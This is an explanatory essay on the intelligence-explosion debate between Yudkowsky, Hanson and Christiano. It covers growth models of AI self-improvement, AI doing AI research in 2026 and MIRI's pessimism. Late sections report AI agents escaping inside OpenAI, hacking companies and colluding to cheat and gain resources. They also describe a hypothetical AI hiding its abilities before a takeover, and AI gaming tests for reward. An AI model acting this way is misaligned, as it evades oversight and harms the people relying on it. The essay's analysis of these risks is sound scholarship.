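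I. J. Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine far better than people at everything. Yudkowsky thought this was much more than necessary, since natural selection had produced people without any foresight. He estimated a range for the ability needed to start a takeoff. The lower end was optimizing compilers and genetic algorithms (programs that improve designs by mutation and selection), which had not started one. The upper end was an AI equal to von Neumann that ran fast and in many copies. If that AI could not build something better than itself, he reasoned, neither could people. His best guess was somewhere in the middle, so a takeoff might begin with an AI that was good at computer science but still bad at persuading people.

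### Conditions for a local or global takeoff

To separate locality from speed, Yudkowsky listed the conditions that would favour each extreme.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade code and knowledge |
| Projects | Few and secretive | Many, with innovations for sale |
| Main source of progress | The leading AI's work on itself | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
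| Effect of more hardware | The AI remains a single agent | Large AIs split into parts with their own goals |
| Late stages | A jump turns a week's lead into dominance | Leads stay small and laggards catch up |

Real cases could combine features from both columns, but very high returns would make a takeoff local almost regardless of the other factors. If a discovery led to superintelligence in five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in time. Even a global takeoff might leave people behind if improvements spread only among AIs.

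Yudkowsky also thought a single AI could compete with the whole world because people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, and won after four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.

Progress in computer chess also moved Yudkowsky some way towards Hanson's view. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, and used about a fifth of the computing power. Progress had been especially fast since programmers began to publish their code. Together with Hanson's argument that successful designs become more alike, this evidence persuaded Yudkowsky that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected a local one.

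### The model that was never finished

The paper has few equations and fits none of them to data. Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem and proposed three steps towards a formal theory. Researchers would first turn each position into explicit growth curves and state which curves its supporters think history has ruled out. They would put the positions into a common framework, so that readers could compare their assumptions. Finally, they would weight a wide range of possible curves by simplicity, update the weights on the historical evidence and calculate what to expect. He thought early attempts would most likely produce the answer "Dunno".

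Yudkowsky hoped economists would take up the problem. Economists and others have since built growth models of automated AI research, which covers part of the first step, but nobody appears to have completed all three steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, still lists a model of an actual intelligence explosion as missing.

The paper describes the usual approach, which starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones:

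dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For automated AI research, A becomes the efficiency of AI software. If AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, their labour is L = CA, and so

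dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The percentage growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, every doubling of efficiency makes the growth rate about 15 per cent higher. With β = 0.9 instead, every doubling makes it about 13 per cent lower. Progress then slows in percentage terms but does not stop, so the model allows a wide range of outcomes between stagnation and explosive growth.

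Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from evidence on past algorithms that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns even without more chips. Training a new system takes months and experiments require computing power, but they thought both obstacles might have workarounds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. Because this loop runs through the wider economy, it could speed up a takeoff without making it local.

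These models mostly measure how much work AIs can do, the kind of return Yudkowsky ranked lowest. The Forethought paper therefore treats the models as something like a lower bound. It also returns to the problem of the late neutrons, which it calls "generation time", the time one round of improvement takes. An AI may revise the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time.

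### AI doing AI research in 2026

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how some people see the use of AI in AI research as the start of Good's loop, while others see an ordinary change of tools, like spreadsheets replacing paper. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that AI did 26 per cent of its AI research and development under only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

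Research has sped up much less than coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. But in August the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Häggström had worried about this bottleneck. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

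The remaining work seems to include much of the judgment. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were slow to abandon failing approaches.

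AI may learn to do this part of the work too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to, because much of AI research has results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a critic who thinks the hard part is deciding what to measure.

"Bottleneck or breakthrough" was a claim about an AI working without outside help. Today's systems get a great deal of help, and without it they would probably get stuck, as the claim allows. But the claim has little bearing on the stage that AI companies have reached, in which AI does a large and growing share of the research and people do what it cannot. This stage could give governments time to react, though a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months suggests that it may be short. How it ends depends on whether AI can take over the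 remaining work. If it can, the time it takes to run experiments and train the next model will limit progress.

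## Later evidence and MIRI's turn to pessimism

In 2013 Yudkowsky expected a fast, local takeoff but still thought it could go well. He wrote in the technical report that a hard takeoff was "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one". The result would depend on the AI's goals, and therefore on whether its programmers had solved the problem of Friendly AI. Higher returns on cognitive reinvestment would make the outcome depend more on what people had done beforehand, and that greater dependence could help as well as harm.

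Yudkowsky still hoped that the AI that took off would be Friendly. A local takeoff was an advantage for that plan, because one careful team could succeed without persuading every other developer to be careful too. In a 2015 article from the Future of Life Institute, he recalled realising "with some dismay" that making the AI Friendly would be technically very hard, even compared with building a superintelligent machine. In 2013 a largely new staff at MIRI took on these technical problems.

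### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human player. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and used a single network to suggest moves and judge positions, whereas the original AlphaGo had learned from expert games and used a separate network for each task.

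Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero favoured his position over Hanson's. Hanson had considered accumulated knowledge more important than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero had a simpler architecture and played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI developers to depend on parts made by many other firms, and DeepMind had needed few of them. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than all of them. No AI had redesigned itself in that time, so Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

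Hanson thought a Go program provided little evidence about general AI. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big jump in a narrow product. But he argued that an AI able to do almost every job in the economy would have a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, and that nations grow steadily because no single innovation matters much to the whole. He asked believers in a local takeoff to collect data on many software projects and show that AI innovations were unusually large and general.

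Go also suits self-play unusually well. The rules specify exactly what each move does and who has won, so a program can generate as much experience as its hardware allows. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games in its three days of training, using far more than the four chips it needed for a match. Few real jobs can be simulated so easily. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and challenged Hanson's side to say in advance that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI would learn slowly. DeepMind's lead was also short-lived, since Facebook released a program of similar strength, along with its code, in May 2018.

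### The dialogues with Paul Christiano

By 2021 brain emulation looked much further away than AI based on machine learning. The main defender of gradual progress was Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback. Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent a year. His prediction therefore implies several years of extraordinary growth before the fastest changes begin.

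Christiano reasoned that if someone can build an impressive machine, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress can still have sudden effects. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky added that regulators might keep useful AI off the market, in which case people could not rely on economic growth for warning.

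They also returned to chimpanzees. Christiano argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release much unused ability. But AI companies, he said, constantly select for useful abilities and would already have made any easy change that greatly improved their products. Yudkowsky accepted that this could change the shape of the curve, but saw no reason to be confident that it would be smooth. Alexander came to think the chimpanzee comparison was weak evidence. Christiano's point does weaken the comparison, because Yudkowsky had used it as evidence about what happens when someone deliberately improves a mind.

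In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views on EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky suggested that a jump this large at the frontier of AI would refute Christiano's view. By one estimate, DeepMind's earlier MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so he did not find another fourfold gain very surprising, especially since few people had been working on learning from so little data.

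Christiano and Yudkowsky's more useful disagreement was about where the decisive research would happen. Christiano expected many people to work on any problem worth a lot of money, and few giant jumps where many people were already making steady progress. He predicted that more work would go into the research leading to transformative AI than went into language models in 2021. Yudkowsky thought transformative AI might come from research that others had neglected. So far the record favours Christiano, because the most capable systems have come from language models, which now attract enormous investment.

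### Great ability before self-improvement

Yudkowsky revised his account in 2021. He had not expected such simple systems to handle such a wide range of tasks, or to improve so quickly with more computing power. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he had argued in 2008.

The same evidence undercut part of his original argument, which attributed fast progress to recursive self-improvement. He now thought people might build an AI more capable than humans just by scaling up existing methods. This made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at an impressive level before an intelligence explosion, though he was not sure the delay would help.

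Yudkowsky later distinguished two stages of AI progress. In the first, developers improve AI with larger networks and longer training, and he made no firm prediction about how long this would take. In the second, AI is capable enough to continue the improvement itself, and he still expected rapid progress.

This makes it harder to say who won the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky placed his and Hanson's views on a single scale, from slow to fast progress, and progress has been fast. But the two had also disagreed about where the gains would come from and how widely developers would share them.

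### How the forecasts compare with the record

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Much of GPT-3's improvement therefore came from buying more computing power, whereas in 2013 Yudkowsky had ranked larger minds below better-designed ones. Algorithms still mattered, since both models used the transformer, a network design from 2017, and later training methods brought further gains.

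Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about knowledge. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, which fits Hanson's view that a capable mind needs a vast amount of knowledge. But they absorb this knowledge with a fairly simple general method, as Yudkowsky expected, and nobody has to enter it fact by fact, as in Cyc. Hanson's forecast that brain emulations would come first now looks wrong.

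The gap between leading developers has been closer to what Hanson expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released comparable models within months of one another, and none has kept a public lead for long. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so the real gaps may be larger. Yudkowsky's prediction was also mainly about what happens once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Even if several companies reached that point almost together, one could still gain a large lead afterwards.

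Protein structure prediction gives a more direct test. The 2013 report sketches a hard takeoff in which an AI first makes all the easy improvements and is then clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and builds molecular factories from the proteins they send back. Soon it has its own nanotechnology and starts making much faster processors.

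DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the structure problem for single proteins in 2020, but it was a specialised program that could not have planned any of the other steps. Six years later, nobody has the nanotechnology in the sketch, and designing a working factory out of new proteins takes much more than knowing a protein's shape. Yudkowsky overestimated how much general intelligence the structure problem required. He had warned that such detailed stories contain many extra assumptions, so one wrong story does not refute his theory.

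In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), MIRI still cites protein folding and Go as cases where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing them. In both cases researchers had a clear measure of success. Language models, by contrast, have spent years ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. MIRI expects this pattern from weak AI but thinks strong AI will move well outside the human range.

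### From Friendly AI to "death with dignity"

MIRI's public change of course began in December 2020, when it announced that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, had too little hope left in the programme to keep it as their main effort, and MIRI began looking for other plans.

On 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He began by calling it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky still thought people should keep working to improve the odds of survival, even if the odds stayed poor.

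He gave his reasons in a June 2022 post, *AGI Ruin*. He expected that scientists could solve alignment if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked. But simple solutions can take a long time to find. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function to set how strongly each unit responded, until researchers discovered that a simpler function worked better. Yudkowsky feared that the first AI able to kill everyone would arrive before alignment researchers had made similar discoveries.

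By 2025 MIRI put the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments responded aggressively and soon. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If he stopped saving for retirement around 2016, his pessimism predates MIRI's public announcements.

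Yudkowsky and Soares set out the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported that AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and reached the internet, then hacked other companies in July. They wrote that OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and that groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources.

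These incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of AI before any intelligence explosion, and that there would be some warning of one. Yudkowsky had long doubted that companies and governments would act on such warnings. In 2021 he pointed out that Covid-19 had killed some 600,000 Americans without changing American institutions much, and he expected a smaller AI disaster to prompt bureaucracies to ask for bigger budgets.

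### Which reasons need a fast takeoff

MIRI's stated reasons for pessimism depend on a fast takeoff to different degrees.

| Reason | Does it need a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|
| There will be no time to correct mistakes | Mostly |
| People get only one chance | Partly |
| Training does not reliably set an AI's goals | No |
| Alignment research has made too little progress | No |
| Very capable AI may arrive soon | No |
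| Companies and governments respond badly | No, but less time makes it worse |

If AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, nobody can study the early failures and build a better version. A slower takeoff would let developers test weaker systems and give governments time to act, but it could still end abruptly if an AI concealed its abilities. In another of Alexander's examples, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best strategy is to avoid notice for a year. To outside observers, this would look like a sudden jump, even though the AI had improved steadily.

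In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's whole case rested on an intelligence explosion that it hardly defended. If progress were continuous, she argued, people would have more than one chance to align a superintelligence. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that the AIs in the book's own scenario cannot improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid. People can learn a great deal from earlier space missions, but if they miss the asteroid, they cannot try again.

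Harms is right that practicing on weaker AIs is not a second attempt with the dangerous one. But practice helps more if the dangerous AI closely resembles the last safe one, and a fast takeoff is a major reason to expect them to differ greatly. Harms suggested they might differ whatever the takeoff speed, because an AI too weak to take over has little to gain from plotting. The first AI capable of taking over might therefore also be the first to plot seriously, though he was unsure whether this would happen.

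The problem of setting an AI's goals does not depend on takeoff speed. Developers adjust a modern AI's parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into its code, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. MIRI expects a superintelligence trained this way to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and to treat people as competitors for resources. A slower takeoff would only give researchers more time to solve the problem.

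Shorter timelines also matter even if the takeoff is slow, because they leave less time to prepare before it starts. *The Problem* says MIRI could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030, partly because AI was already speeding up AI research.

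MIRI has also become less committed to a local takeoff. The book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs, and its online supplement says it is hard to predict whether a single one will dominate. This makes MIRI's pessimism less dependent on the position Yudkowsky defended against Hanson, but his old plan loses its main advantage, because one careful team cannot protect everyone by building AI first if many other projects can build dangerous AI. The book therefore calls for a worldwide halt, enforced by treaties and monitoring of AI chips.

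### Christiano and Hanson since 2022

In June 2022 Christiano published a long reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that AI might permanently disempower humanity and that the world was not on track to prevent it. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused two claims: that people would have only one chance with the most dangerous AI, and that they could not learn from earlier ones. He expected AI to improve itself mainly by doing ordinary research and development, with no sharp threshold at which self-improvement began. He argued that other AIs would have transformed research or found less exotic ways to take over long before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology.

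Christiano has since become much more alarmed. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano also considered a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for getting high scores, and that AI can get them by gaming the test as well as by being helpful.

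AI that improves gradually can still become dangerous soon, so his alarm does not mean that he has adopted Yudkowsky's theory. But a takeover within a year would be hard to reconcile with his earlier forecast about economic growth. World output is growing at nowhere near 19 per cent a year, so the long period of visible economic warning would not have happened.

Hanson's views have changed much less. In 2023 he still thought the feared scenario needed several unlikely things to happen together. One AI would have to find a far better way of improving itself than anyone had found before, and the improvement would have to carry over to nearly everything it did. Its owners would have to miss what was happening or fail to stop it, while its goals changed into something that threatened them. The incidents of 2026 make it easier to believe that owners would fail to notice or stop an AI. They are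 weaker evidence that an AI would find such a powerful way of improving itself, because the agents got loose without first making themselves far more intelligent.
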